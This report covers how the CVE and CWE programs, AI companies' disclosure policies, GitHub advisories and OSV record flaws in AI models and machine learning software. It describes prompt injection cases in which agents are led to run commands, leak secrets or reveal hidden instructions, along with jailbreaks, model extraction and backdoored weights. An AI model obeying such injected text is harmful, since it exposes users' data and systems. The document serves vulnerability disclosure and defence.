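The CVE Program had assigned an ID to an attack on a machine learning model years before these cases. Proofpoint Email Protection uses a classifier to score incoming email, and it wrote the scores into each message's headers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker could collect enough of these scores to train a copy of the classifier, then study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would score well.

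MITRE assigned the ID and published the record on 30 March 2020, the same month as CERT/CC's general warning about classifiers. Unlike that warning, the record describes a flaw in one company's product, as it existed "through 2019-09-08". It is a precedent for treating copying a model as a vulnerability.

The Proofpoint entry is a weaker precedent for giving IDs to models, because its ID belongs to the email product, which gave the attacker the scores. Proofpoint could have removed the scores from the email headers without retraining anything, and NVIDIA recommends this kind of fix to prevent model extraction. The case would be stronger evidence against NVIDIA's position if the attack had worked just as well without the scores.

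The record is poor because MITRE entered "n/a" for both vendor and product in the structured fields and gave no weakness type. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* shows no fix or workaround, although the record links to two Proofpoint advisories. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the weakness type as CWE-697 ("incorrect comparison") and the severity as 3.7. That low score reflects the leaked information but not the malicious emails that the information might help deliver.

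### How CWE's AI group wrote the weakness types

The CWE programme's own AI group helped to write or revise the three weakness types most relevant to attacks on models.

CWE-1426 covers products that use generative AI without properly checking its output. MITRE's *CWE-1426* gives the example of a program for chatting with ChatGPT that displayed the model's answers without cleaning them, so code in an answer could run in the user's browser. Members of the group wrote the entry in June and July 2024. The group's chairs and MITRE's project leads decided to publish it quickly and improve it later.

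As of April 2025, MITRE was still telling CNAs not to use CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities, because it expected to revise the entry and because people often misread it as covering any problem with a model's output. MITRE recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injection and CWE-94, code injection, for products that run a model's output as code. It said weakness types for AI are hard to write because researchers had concentrated more on attacks and their effects than on the underlying mistakes. "Prompt injection", for example, names an attack that works against many different weaknesses.

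CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, took longer. Two people submitted proposals in 2023, according to *CWE-1427*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted a new entry in June 2024, and the AI group commented on it over several meetings. MITRE published it that November, with some material from the 2023 proposals.

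The entry covers products that build prompts from outside text in such a way that the model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. This treats prompt injection mainly as the application developer's mistake. But the entry also lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise, if the model's developer doesn't prepare the model for hostile input, and NVIDIA's argument largely excludes that second cause.

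The entry's advice to developers is rather optimistic. CIRCL's fuller copy, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, shows that MITRE rates cleaning up user input as highly effective and separating it from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. David C warns that attackers can endlessly reword hostile phrases, which suggests that the first rating is too high, at least for an assistant that has to accept ordinary language.

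MITRE created CWE-1039, the oldest of the three, in 2018 for systems that recognize things such as images and speech. An attacker might fool such a system with an altered road sign, for example. The July 2024 release marked CWE-1039 as an AI weakness, according to Cisco. MITRE's *CWE-1039* now covers chatbots too, and its examples include jailbreaks, which it describes as "better known as prompt injection attacks".

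That wording confuses prompt injection with jailbreaking, which MITRE warns in CWE-1427 may be a different weakness. A CNA assigning a CVE ID to a jailbreak would probably classify it under CWE-1039, which MITRE allows only after careful review.

MITRE has continued to add AI material. In September 2025 it published CWE-1434, which covers insecure settings for running a generative model (CWE Program, 2025). *News & Events* (2026) describes an April 2026 release that collects AI-related weaknesses in one place, and an October release that lets entries refer to stages of AI development. In September MITRE also announced a new group to unify earlier work on software, hardware and AI. It is unclear whether the AI group will continue separately.

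### Why a weakness type doesn't guarantee an ID

A CWE entry describes a mistake that may or may not allow harm. MITRE's example for CWE-1427 is a chatbot that explains the difference between two weakness types. It builds its prompt from whatever the user enters as the two CWE numbers, so a user can add an instruction and get a pirate-themed haiku about a parrot after the explanation.

The code has the weakness, and the developer can fix it by checking that each entry is a CWE number. But MITRE acknowledges that the attack isn't serious. Only the person who asked for the haiku sees it, and nobody has gained access to anything. A CNA following the CVE rules should not give this chatbot a CVE ID, though the same mistake in the email assistant might well deserve one.

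MITRE describes the consequences of CWE-1427 as "entirely contextual". The model might produce a racial slur that its designer didn't want or, if the product runs the model's output as code, an attacker might take control of a machine. The CVE definition easily covers the takeover but would be hard to apply to the slur alone.

Context also matters for CWE-1039. If a photo album labels a doctored picture of a dog as a cat, no security decision depends on the error. Windows Hello, however, uses a classifier to recognize people and decide who can log in to Windows. In CVE-2025-26644, an attacker at the machine could use manipulated input to pass as someone else. Microsoft assigned the CVE ID, classified the flaw under CWE-1039 and scored it 5.1, according to GCVE's *CWE-1039*. Customers had to install a Windows update.

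A flaw that affects only one company wouldn't normally get a CVE ID either. For example, a bank that finds CWE-1427 in a tool only its own staff use can record the weakness type in its bug tracker and fix the tool without a CVE ID.

### Looking for records about weights or jailbreaks

By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE Records listed CWE-1427, according to CIRCL. These eight are among the most recent:

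| Product | CNA | What an attacker could do | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpsTree REMS | VulnCheck | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | None listed |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | VulDB | Insert text into prompts (effect not described) | 2.53.0 |
| Vikunja veans | VulnCheck | Make a coding agent change code or run commands | 2.7.1 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Amazon | Read passwords and keys that the tool should mask | 0.8.6 |
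| Vibe-Trading | VulnCheck | Run commands with full control of the system | 0.1.7 |
| LangAlpha | VulnCheck | Run code in the agent's workspace and steal secrets | None listed |
| Lavish | GitHub | Read local files and send prompts to an agent | 0.1.43 |
| GitLab | GitLab | Cause commands to run under other users' names | 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 |

All eight products are software. DeepSeek makes models, but DeepSeek-Reasonix is a program from a developer called esengine, and the flaw is in one of its source files. Anyone who searched the CVE list for model names would need to exclude entries like this.

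None of the 21 CVE records checked listed a set of weights as the affected product. Sixteen were filed under CWE-1427 and three under CWE-1039, and the other two were EchoLeak and the Proofpoint record. This is weak evidence about the whole CVE list, because CWE-1427 concerns how a product builds prompts, so nearly any record filed under it will be about an application. A record for backdoored weights would probably be filed under a different CWE or none, and the check didn't cover the rest of the list.

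With the same caveat, none of the 21 records describes a jailbreak whose only effect is a forbidden answer. The nearest is CVE-2026-126767 in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. A logged-in user could get the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The attack used no third-party text, so it closely resembled a jailbreak. VulnCheck, a security company that acts as a CNA, assigned the ID and scored the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 4.0. The score reflects a small loss of confidentiality, which a jailbreak that produced weapon instructions wouldn't cause.

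VulnCheck's decision is defensible, but it depends on treating those instructions as a secret. MITRE advises developers to keep secrets out of a model's instructions because anything the model receives may appear in its output. If REMS's developer had followed that advice, the hidden instructions would have been of little use to an attacker. The record's main justification is that the instructions would help someone plan further prompt injections.

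The Windows Hello case is probably the closest of the 21 to a flaw in a model, since the recognition system itself accepted the wrong input. Microsoft may have fixed it by retraining a model, as Apple did with Face ID, or by adding a check around the model. In either case, customers received a numbered Windows update, so Microsoft did not need to give the model its own ID.

### What the accepted cases have in common

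In nearly all the accepted cases, an attacker gains something that a named application should have protected. In the GitLab and EchoLeak cases this was private data, and for the coding agents it was usually the ability to run commands. The CNA could normally list affected versions, and six of the eight products in the table have a fixed version. These cases match the view Keller attributes to the AI working group, that a prompt injection can qualify if it leads to a familiar security problem.

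Some records also cite the lack of an ordinary safeguard. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha both let a model's commands run without a list of permitted commands or a person's approval. A developer can add either safeguard without changing the model. Lavish had a more conventional flaw. Its local server didn't check where requests came from, so any website the user visited could read files and pass text to the agent. GitHub listed four weakness types for it, three of them unrelated to AI.

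A flaw can receive an ID without a fixed version, as LangAlpha and REMS show. Here, practice differs most clearly from NVIDIA's view that an ID should help users fix something.

### Where CNAs have been inconsistent

CNAs have filed similar prompt injections under quite different weakness types. GitLab and Tenable chose CWE-1427, while Microsoft chose CWE-77 for EchoLeak. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, chose CWE-1039 for CVE-2025-3578, a flaw in AiDex that let a logged-in user misuse the chatbot to see other people's credentials and create accounts. The flaw, which AiDex's developers fixed in version 1.7, resembles GitLab's far more than it resembles the altered road signs associated with CWE-1039.

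MITRE's guidance is partly responsible, because it suggests that CWE-1427 may be the wrong type when the hostile text comes from an outside source, such as a web page, but doesn't recommend a replacement. VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, although it describes both as "indirect" prompt injection. VulDB gave DeepSeek-Reasonix a second type, CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data.

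Other entries look like plain mistakes. Johnson Controls filed a flaw in an installer for its building-control software under CWE-1427, but the record describes "search order hijacking", where an attacker gets a program to load a malicious file from the wrong folder. The usual type for that is CWE-427, so the extra 1 is probably a typo. Cisco filed a flaw in the part of its Snort software that inspects file transfers under CWE-1039, without mentioning machine learning.

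Severity scores vary for similar effects, even within one CNA. VulnCheck scored a flaw in Vibe-Trading 8.7 and one in Vikunja veans 2.1, though both let an attacker get an agent to run commands. Some of the gap is reasonable, because the Vikunja attacker needs permission to edit a project, while the Vibe-Trading attacker can plant instructions on any web page the agent reads. But VulnCheck also rated the possible damage to Vikunja's users as low, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that can run commands on a developer's machine.

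CNAs also differ on how much harm a prompt injection must do to receive a CVE ID. GitLab's record identifies the private data at risk. Tenable's record on Windsurf describes no harm beyond the tool following instructions in a file name, and its severity score is based on minor effects of every kind. A coding tool that follows a stranger's instructions could do serious damage, so the ID may be justified even though the record doesn't describe that damage.

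Even when a CNA gets the type right, the version numbers can be wrong. In November 2025 Salesforce published two records for each of two AI coding tools, one for code injection and one for tampering with settings files. Each settings-file record gives two conflicting version ranges, one written for people and one attached to the product's standard name. For Anypoint Code Builder, the first covers everything before 1.12.1 and the second stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that relied on the second range would report version 1.12.0 as safe.

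## Hosted models and AI companies that number their own flaws

A hosted model runs only on its maker's servers, so customers can't check a doubtful version range against an installed copy, as they can with software they run themselves. The maker can change the model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it at any time without telling them.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a fix. Suppose a researcher reports on Monday that a hosted email assistant leaks private mail, and by Friday the attack has stopped working. The company may have made the assistant ask before it sends anything, which would be a real fix. Or it may have blocked only the researcher's exact wording, or the attack may have failed by chance. If the assistant were a downloaded program, the researcher could compare the old code with the new, but because it is hosted, they can only try some rewordings and otherwise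 have to trust the company.

### CVE IDs that require no action

Cloud companies used to disclose flaws in their services only when customers had to do something. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the reasoning that customers with no update to install didn't need the information. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act.

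Microsoft cited version 4.0 of the CVE rules, which the Board had approved the month before. Those rules recommend disclosing a vulnerability and assigning an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft stressed the word "or" because it lets a serious flaw qualify even if customers don't need to act. The current rules keep this wording.

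Kovacs reports in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* that Google Cloud made a similar promise that November, and that Amazon's cloud division was already issuing IDs for its own services. CVE Board members discussed Google's plan in December and worried that other CNAs would misunderstand what the rules now required of them, according to the CVE Program minutes.

If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". It must not use the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. A flaw in a model that is both downloadable and available on its maker's servers would therefore not get the tag, and the CNA would need to explain in the record which users have to act.

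One of Google's early no-action records, the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-12236* (2024), concerns Gemini, a hosted AI model. Some companies put a virtual fence around their data in Google's cloud, and someone could get data past that fence by giving the Gemini programming interface a specially written image address. Google changed the interface to return an error in such cases. The flaw was in how the service fetched files, so Google could fix it without retraining Gemini.

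The record gives the affected version as "0" and doesn't include the date of Google's change. A customer who wanted to search old logs for signs of an attack wouldn't know where to stop. According to vuln.today, a 2026 record for Vertex AI Search for Commerce, another hosted Google product, lists versions before 27 April 2026 as affected, so customers know where to stop. Dates like this are a reasonable answer to the AI working group's question about services that change every day, at least for flaws that the provider fixes all at once.

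Google doesn't apply a consistent severity threshold when it assigns CVE IDs. The Gemini flaw got one with a score of 6.8, which is only "medium". In September 2025, Google Cloud announced that it had fixed high-severity flaws in its reporting tool Looker Studio that had allowed unauthorized access to data, but its bulletin gave no CVE ID. A critical flaw in three other hosted products did get one in 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*.

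Customers also have to take no-action records largely on trust. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Microsoft said each of several cloud flaws had "already been fully mitigated". One flaw, in Power Apps, a tool for building business software, could have disclosed information. Customers can't test Microsoft's assurance, but without the records they wouldn't have known to ask about the flaws. Microsoft accepts that some customers don't want to spend time on no-action records and lets them filter these out.

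### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. It leaves out most flaws in hosted models, through several separate clauses.

OpenAI's policy covers flaws discovered outside its "standard internal security processes". If the company's own testers find a flaw in a program that people have downloaded, the policy doesn't promise an ID, although users need the update just as much. The CVE rules apply regardless of who found the flaw. Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, was more open in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2024), where he discussed AI flaws that Google's own teams had found and urged AI vendors to share such research.

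A flaw must be able to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, the software it distributes, or data. This requirement leaves out the part of the CVE definition about security policies, which might cover a jailbreak.

**Model behaviour.** The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI calls these vulnerabilities but wants them reported through other channels. One is a bounty programme for safety and abuse risks, which can pay researchers for flaws that will never get a CVE ID. According to SecurityWeek, the programme accepts reports of ways around OpenAI's abuse protections if they could lead to material harm, and it covers products that act on a user's behalf, such as the company's web browser and its coding tool Codex.

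OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks the reporter to keep the details private until it has a fix or a good enough mitigation, and sets no limit on how long that may take. A reporter who agrees could wait a long time to publish if retraining only reduces the flaw.

**Software and servers.** OpenAI will generally assign IDs for flaws in software it distributes, and will generally not reserve them for "server-side issues". The server-side exclusion is the most important clause for hosted models. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the CVE rules, which forbid deciding whether to assign an ID by type of technology and name cloud as an example. OpenAI could reply that it excludes these issues because users have nothing to install, so an ID would be of little use. The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions. But the rules recommend an ID for any vulnerability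 that could cause significant harm, so the reply is more convincing for minor server flaws than for serious ones.

OpenAI assigns IDs only to flaws that are exploitable and "important". It won't assign them for misconfigurations, purely informational findings, or changes that only add an extra layer of defence. Excluding misconfigurations is sensible if the term covers only customers' mistakes, but it conflicts with the CVE rules if the term also covers insecure settings that OpenAI ships by default.

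OpenAI often reserves an ID once it has confirmed a flaw and begun work on a fix, and it tells the reporter the number. It later publishes the record with a link to an advisory, and credits the reporter on request.

At least one flaw in a hosted OpenAI product had a CVE ID before the policy came out. CVE-2025-7021 concerns Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its user. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* describes an attack that filled the screen with fake browser controls to capture passwords and other private information. Under the current policy, OpenAI would probably not reserve an ID for a flaw like this if the company could fix it entirely on its own servers.

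### The five example flaws under OpenAI's policy

The table assumes that an outside researcher found each flaw in an OpenAI product and that it is serious.

| Example flaw | ID if OpenAI distributes the product | ID if the product runs on OpenAI's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in a model server | Yes | Generally no |
| Code execution on loading a model file | Yes | Generally no |
| Prompt injection that leaks data | Probably | Generally no |
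| Jailbreak | No | No |
| Backdoor in published weights | Unclear | Does not arise |

A memory bug like Ollama's would get an ID if it were in a program on one person's computer. The same bug on OpenAI's servers generally wouldn't get one, even though it could expose pieces of many customers' conversations. Those customers would have no patch to install, but some might want to change any passwords they had typed into a chat.

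Prompt injection is harder to classify. An assistant that sends private mail to a stranger has plainly compromised confidentiality, so the flaw falls within the policy. But OpenAI could also describe it as model behaviour, which the policy excludes. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted assistant, because the server-side clause would normally rule out an ID. Microsoft, however, assigned an ID to EchoLeak, a very similar flaw that it also fixed on its own servers.

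OpenAI publishes some models as downloadable weights, including gpt-oss-20b. If the official gpt-oss-20b file contained a backdoor, a researcher could argue that the weights are software OpenAI distributes and that a hidden trigger threatens the integrity of users' systems. OpenAI could answer that the flaw lies in the model's behaviour. The policy doesn't mention weights, so either reading is possible. If someone else altered a copy and posted it on another site, OpenAI wouldn't be the distributor and a different CNA would have to decide.

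### What a scope does and doesn't settle

The CVE Program approves each CNA's scope and publishes it in a list of partners. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). OpenAI says its own role covers vulnerabilities in its products and services.

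Both descriptions are broad enough to include a hosted model. But a scope only determines which organisation gets the first chance to assign an ID, not whether a given behaviour is a vulnerability. Anthropic could assign an ID to every flaw within its scope but never to a jailbreak, if it doesn't consider jailbreaks vulnerabilities. Because its scope includes "services", however, Anthropic can't say that a flaw on its servers is out of scope.

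Anthropic's products had CVE IDs before the company became a CNA. For example, CVE-2026-54316, from June 2026, describes a way to extract data from Claude Code, a coding tool that users install, through a website the tool had approved in advance. Like the prompt injection records for other companies' products, it describes a flaw in an application.

Microsoft and Google have made the strongest promises to assign IDs to flaws in hosted services, but only for critical flaws. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden answers scores 0 under CVSS, so all four companies could treat it the same way, even though they disagree about server flaws.

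Some CNAs' scopes also cover other people's products. According to an old CVE Program partner list, Google's Android team could assign CVE IDs to flaws it discovered in third-party software, unless another CNA's scope covered them. This kind of scope matters when AI companies use their models to look for bugs.

In its disclosure policy on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw that affects several companies' models to report it to each company. Because the companies have different rules, one might assign an ID while another declines to do so for much the same problem.

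### When a company declines

The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) include a comment that the program has no way to block an assignment. A company that is a CNA can decline to write a record, but somebody else will probably write it, and the company can then dispute it.

Under the CVE Program rules, a CNA that documents in advance that it won't assign an ID counts as having refused, so if the flaw is already public, the case can go to a Root without the 72-hour wait. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks looks like a refusal of this kind. Its clause on server-side issues is less clear, because the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

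If the flaw isn't public, the next step depends on OpenAI's reason for declining. A server flaw that the company admits is real can go to a CNA of last resort, but a jailbreak would probably have to go through a dispute.

The August 2026 rules added some protection against secrecy agreements by requiring each CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A company that accepts reports only through a bug bounty with a binding promise of silence would lose its right to decide first. OpenAI's request for confidentiality probably wouldn't have that effect, since it is only a request.

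A lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the rules. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program forum in July 2026 that CNAs of last resort rely on suppliers for knowledge of their products, and he described growing backlogs. With a hosted model, the supplier that declined is usually the only organisation with the logs and the old version. A researcher who didn't save dated prompts and outputs before reporting the flaw may have no proof of it once the company has changed the model.

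### The pilot for AI companies that find flaws

In 2026 the CVE Program began its Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot, which creates a role for leading AI companies that use their models to find flaws in software. The pilot is to run for six months, after which the program will review it and decide whether to continue, change or end it.

The pilot exists because of the volume of candidate flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had found 37,966 in other people's software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, and the findings had led to 733 advisories with CVE or GHSA identifiers. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play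 Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

A company in the pilot has to reproduce each flaw, have a person confirm it, and propose a fix where it can. It may not assign an ID if the supplier of the flawed product is a CNA. Otherwise, it tells the supplier about the flaw and explains that the supplier can choose any CNA to assign an ID. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can do so and publish the record. It should not assign an ID if the flaw can be reached only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real importance for security.

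The pilot's detailed requirements are about contacting other suppliers. One sentence in the pilot document, about focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications", could mean that the labs should examine their own models if read alone. Board members agreed in August that the pilot works within existing rules and scopes, according to the CVE Program minutes. They asked a small group to look further at scope, duplicate findings and who gets credit, none of which concerns what counts as a flaw in a model.

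AI companies already separate reporting flaws in other organizations' software from handling flaws in their own. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in third-party software, and a different policy covers flaws in its own. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to software that Claude has examined, and generally not to outsiders' reports about Anthropic.

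The pilot's requirements also make it poorly suited to numbering flaws in hosted models. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in Claude, it couldn't use its pilot role to assign an ID, because Anthropic is a CNA. A participant must also identify the flawed product by a repository or a download, which a hosted model doesn't have.

Downloadable weights from a publisher that isn't a CNA come closer to qualifying for an ID. If an AI company found a backdoor in such a file, it could point to the download, notify the publisher and assign an ID after 72 hours. But its staff would first have to decide whether weights are a product and whether the backdoor is a vulnerability, and the pilot includes no new guidance on either question.

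## How GitHub advisories and OSV record flaws in machine learning packages

The CVE rules leave open whether a file of model weights is a product. The GitHub Advisory Database and OSV usually identify a product as a package from a recognized registry, a public site that distributes code under unique names. Python programmers install PyTorch, vLLM and many other machine learning libraries from PyPI, a registry both databases cover. Neither database recognizes Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as a registry.

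### How GitHub reviews an advisory

Most advisories that GitHub reviews start in one of two ways. A project's maintainers can draft an advisory privately on GitHub, develop a fix in a temporary private copy of the code, and then publish the advisory. Otherwise, GitHub imports an entry from NVD or, less often, from a database for one programming language.

GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) describes how its curators review a reported flaw. They match the flaw to a package, compare the affected and fixed versions with the package's release history, look for duplicates, and check the weakness type and severity score. This takes a few minutes if the report is complete. If the report names the package "foo" but not its registry, the curator has to work out which registry's "foo" is affected. If it gives no version range, the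 curator reconstructs one from the project's commits (saved changes to its code). Anyone can propose a correction after publication.

The package name matters because Dependabot, a GitHub tool, uses it to warn a project's owners when a reviewed advisory covers a package the project depends on. If the advisory gives the name of the upstream project and the registry lists the package under a different name, Dependabot may never send the alert.

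GitHub also automatically copies NVD entries into its database and labels them "unreviewed", and Dependabot ignores them. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, counted 288,604 advisories in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed only 8.2%. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* explains that curators have looked at most of the others and found that they don't affect any package from a supported registry. "Unreviewed" therefore often means "out of scope". A flaw in an office router would stay in this group, as would a flaw in an AI tool distributed only from its developer's website.

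Python packages accounted for 3,872 of the reviewed advisories. For advisories published after June 2022, Segal and colleagues found that reviews took a median of less than a day, whether the advisory came from a maintainer or from NVD. The median delay between the release of a fix and the review was longer, at 2 days for maintainers' advisories and 28 days for those from NVD. During that delay, attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw, while Dependabot's users get no warning.

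Averages are much higher than medians because some advisories wait for years. In the researchers' model of the queue, 3.413 advisories arrive each day and reviewers can handle 3.433. The average wait is one divided by the difference, or 50 days. The 47% of advisories that go through NVD first take about 167 days longer, which brings the overall average to 129 days. The researchers chose the reviewers' capacity to fit the observed delays rather than measuring it directly. But in this model, a small rise in reports can cause a much longer wait.

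In May 2026, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. Review times grew to about a week after mid-April, and then to several weeks for many advisories. GitHub prioritizes critical flaws, so a moderate flaw in a little-used machine learning library is likely to wait longer.

### Malware advisories

A malware advisory warns about a package that someone made harmful on purpose. It lists no fixed version because the only safe response is to remove the package. GitHub (2022) noted when it began publishing these advisories that malware isn't eligible for the usual process for getting a CVE ID. A malicious package can therefore have a GHSA identifier but no CVE ID.

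For four years, GitHub's malware advisories covered only npm, the main registry for JavaScript. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced on 28 July that the database would also import reports from a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The advisories now cover eight registries, including PyPI, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. Project owners have to turn on Dependabot's alerts for malicious packages.

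Nobody at GitHub reads a malware advisory before it is published, because a package that steals passwords can do a lot of damage while the advisory waits for review. A false report could therefore label a popular library as malware. To limit this risk, GitHub's import program stops and publishes nothing if a batch is unusually large, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. The program also skips reports that GitHub itself sent to OpenSSF, which in tests made up more than half of the new npm reports each month.

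### How an OSV record works

GitHub publishes its advisories in the OSV format, which many other databases also use. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) requires only an identifier, the time of the last change and the version of the format, so a flaw doesn't need a CVE ID. A useful record also names a package and its ecosystem, usually its registry. Both are necessary because npm and PyPI have unrelated packages called "zlib".

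A record can list every affected version or give ranges. A range is a series of events, such as "introduced in 1.0.0, fixed in 1.0.2, introduced in 3.0.0, fixed in 3.2.5". A scanner checks version 3.1.0 by going through these events in order. The flaw came back in 3.0.0 and wasn't fixed again until 3.2.5, so the scanner reports 3.1.0 as affected. It would report 2.0.0 as unaffected.

If no fix exists, the record can give the last version known to be affected. Scanners then treat every later version as safe, though some may still be vulnerable. The same problem arises with Tenable's record for Windsurf, which lists only one version.

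Some software, including much of the code written in C and C++, has no registry. Its records can identify affected versions by commits in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. A version counts as affected if its history includes the commit that introduced the flaw but not one that fixed it. Developers often copy a fix into several older release series, and the record has to list each copy, or a scanner will report repaired versions as vulnerable.

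OSV records can refer to each other in three ways:

- **Aliases** are identifiers for the same flaw. If A is an alias of B and B is an alias of C, then A is also an alias of C.
- **Upstream** points from a distributor's record to the original flaw. A Linux distribution that includes a faulty library would use this field, and one record can cover several flaws.
- **Related** covers flaws that are similar or that fit neither of the other definitions.

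### One PyTorch flaw in four records

CVE-2025-32434 is an example of a flaw that lets a model file run code when it is loaded. PyTorch's documentation treated loading these files with the "weights_only" setting as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. Because the recommended protection had failed, the CNA didn't have to decide whether the well-known dangers of pickle files count as a vulnerability.

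GitHub was the CVE Numbering Authority for CVE-2025-32434, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) shows that the CVE Record cites GitHub's advisory as its source. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the main fields of the CVE Record. OSV has three records for the flaw. *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) is a copy of GitHub's advisory, *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) comes from the Python community's advisory database, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) was converted automatically from the CVE Record.

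| Field | CVE Record | GitHub advisory | Python database | OSV's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32434 | GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 | PYSEC-2025-41 | CVE-2025-32434 |
| Published on 18 April 2025 (UTC) | 15:48 | 15:19 | 16:15 | 15:48 |
| Product or package | pytorch | torch, on PyPI | torch, on PyPI | None, only a Git repository |
| Affected versions | Before 2.6.0 | Before 2.6.0, with 38 releases listed | Before 2.6.0, with the same 38 releases | Commits before 2.6.0, with a list of Git tags |
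| Weakness type | CWE-502 | CWE-502 | None | CWE-502 |
| CVSS version | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

All four list version 2.6.0 as the one that fixed the flaw. GitHub published its advisory 29 minutes before the CVE Record came out, and the advisory had reviewed status from the start.

The product names differ because the project is called PyTorch but its PyPI package is called "torch". A scanner that looks for "pytorch" in a list of installed Python packages could miss it. GitLab's own advisory database has separate entries for the flaw under "pytorch" and "torch", which avoids missed alerts but counts the flaw twice.

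The version lists differ much more. The two PyPI records list the 38 releases from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. OSV's conversion lists Git tags, the labels that developers attach to particular commits. These include eight trial versions of 2.6.0 and dozens of labels from internal testing, but none of the 38 releases. PyTorch's developers probably prepare each release on a separate branch, and the conversion seems to have collected only the tags in the history of 2.6.0. Some of the trial versions may already have contained the fix.

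A scanner that used only the list in OSV's conversion would report PyTorch 2.5.1 as safe. Chang and Cox warn against relying on such lists and recommend that scanners compare commits. That method would mark 2.5.1 as affected because its history doesn't include the fix. The faulty list should do little harm, because anyone who searches OSV for the "torch" package gets the two correct records.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under the older version. Both scores are calculated for an attack that needs no action by a victim. That is reasonable for a service that opens uploaded models automatically, but less so for a researcher who must choose to download and open the file.

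The flaw has at least seven identifiers. OSV lists the CVE, GHSA and PYSEC identifiers as aliases, along with one from Bitnami, which packages software for companies. It lists a fifth, from the software distributor Chainguard, as related. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists two more, one from the Linux distribution Debian and one from the European Union's vulnerability database. Someone who counts records without checking the links between them could count this flaw several times.

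### TensorFlow's three packages

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has been available on PyPI as "tensorflow", "tensorflow-cpu" and "tensorflow-gpu". The three packages share much of their code, so a flaw in one is often in all of them.

OSV's public interface lets users look up records by identifier. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-960* (2026) is a tensorflow-gpu record about CVE-2023-25658, which lets malformed input make TensorFlow read past the end of a block of memory. The record has five aliases, two of which are also PYSEC identifiers. Another tensorflow-gpu record, PYSEC-2022-127, is about unsafe temporary files (CVE-2022-23563). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3253* (2026) covers the same flaw in the main package.

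| Type of identifier | CVE-2023-25658 | CVE-2022-23563 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | 1 | 1 |
| GHSA | 1 | 1 |
| Bitnami | 1 | 1 |
| PYSEC | 3 | At least 3 |
| Total | 6 | At least 6 |

The Python database therefore creates several records for one flaw, probably one for each package. GitHub can list several packages in one advisory. Listings by ecosyste.ms, a service that collects advisories, show some GitHub advisories that cover all three packages and others that cover only one or two. GitHub's approach avoids duplicate records but still depends on a curator or maintainer naming every package.

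Separate records of the same flaw can also differ. OSV's *PYSEC-2022-127* (2022) lists tensorflow-gpu versions up to 2.6.2 as affected by the temporary-file flaw, while the record for the main package also includes 2.7.0. The GPU record probably omits an affected version, since the record for the memory flaw shows that tensorflow-gpu 2.7.0 existed. The record for the main package appeared in July 2026, more than four years after the one for the GPU package.

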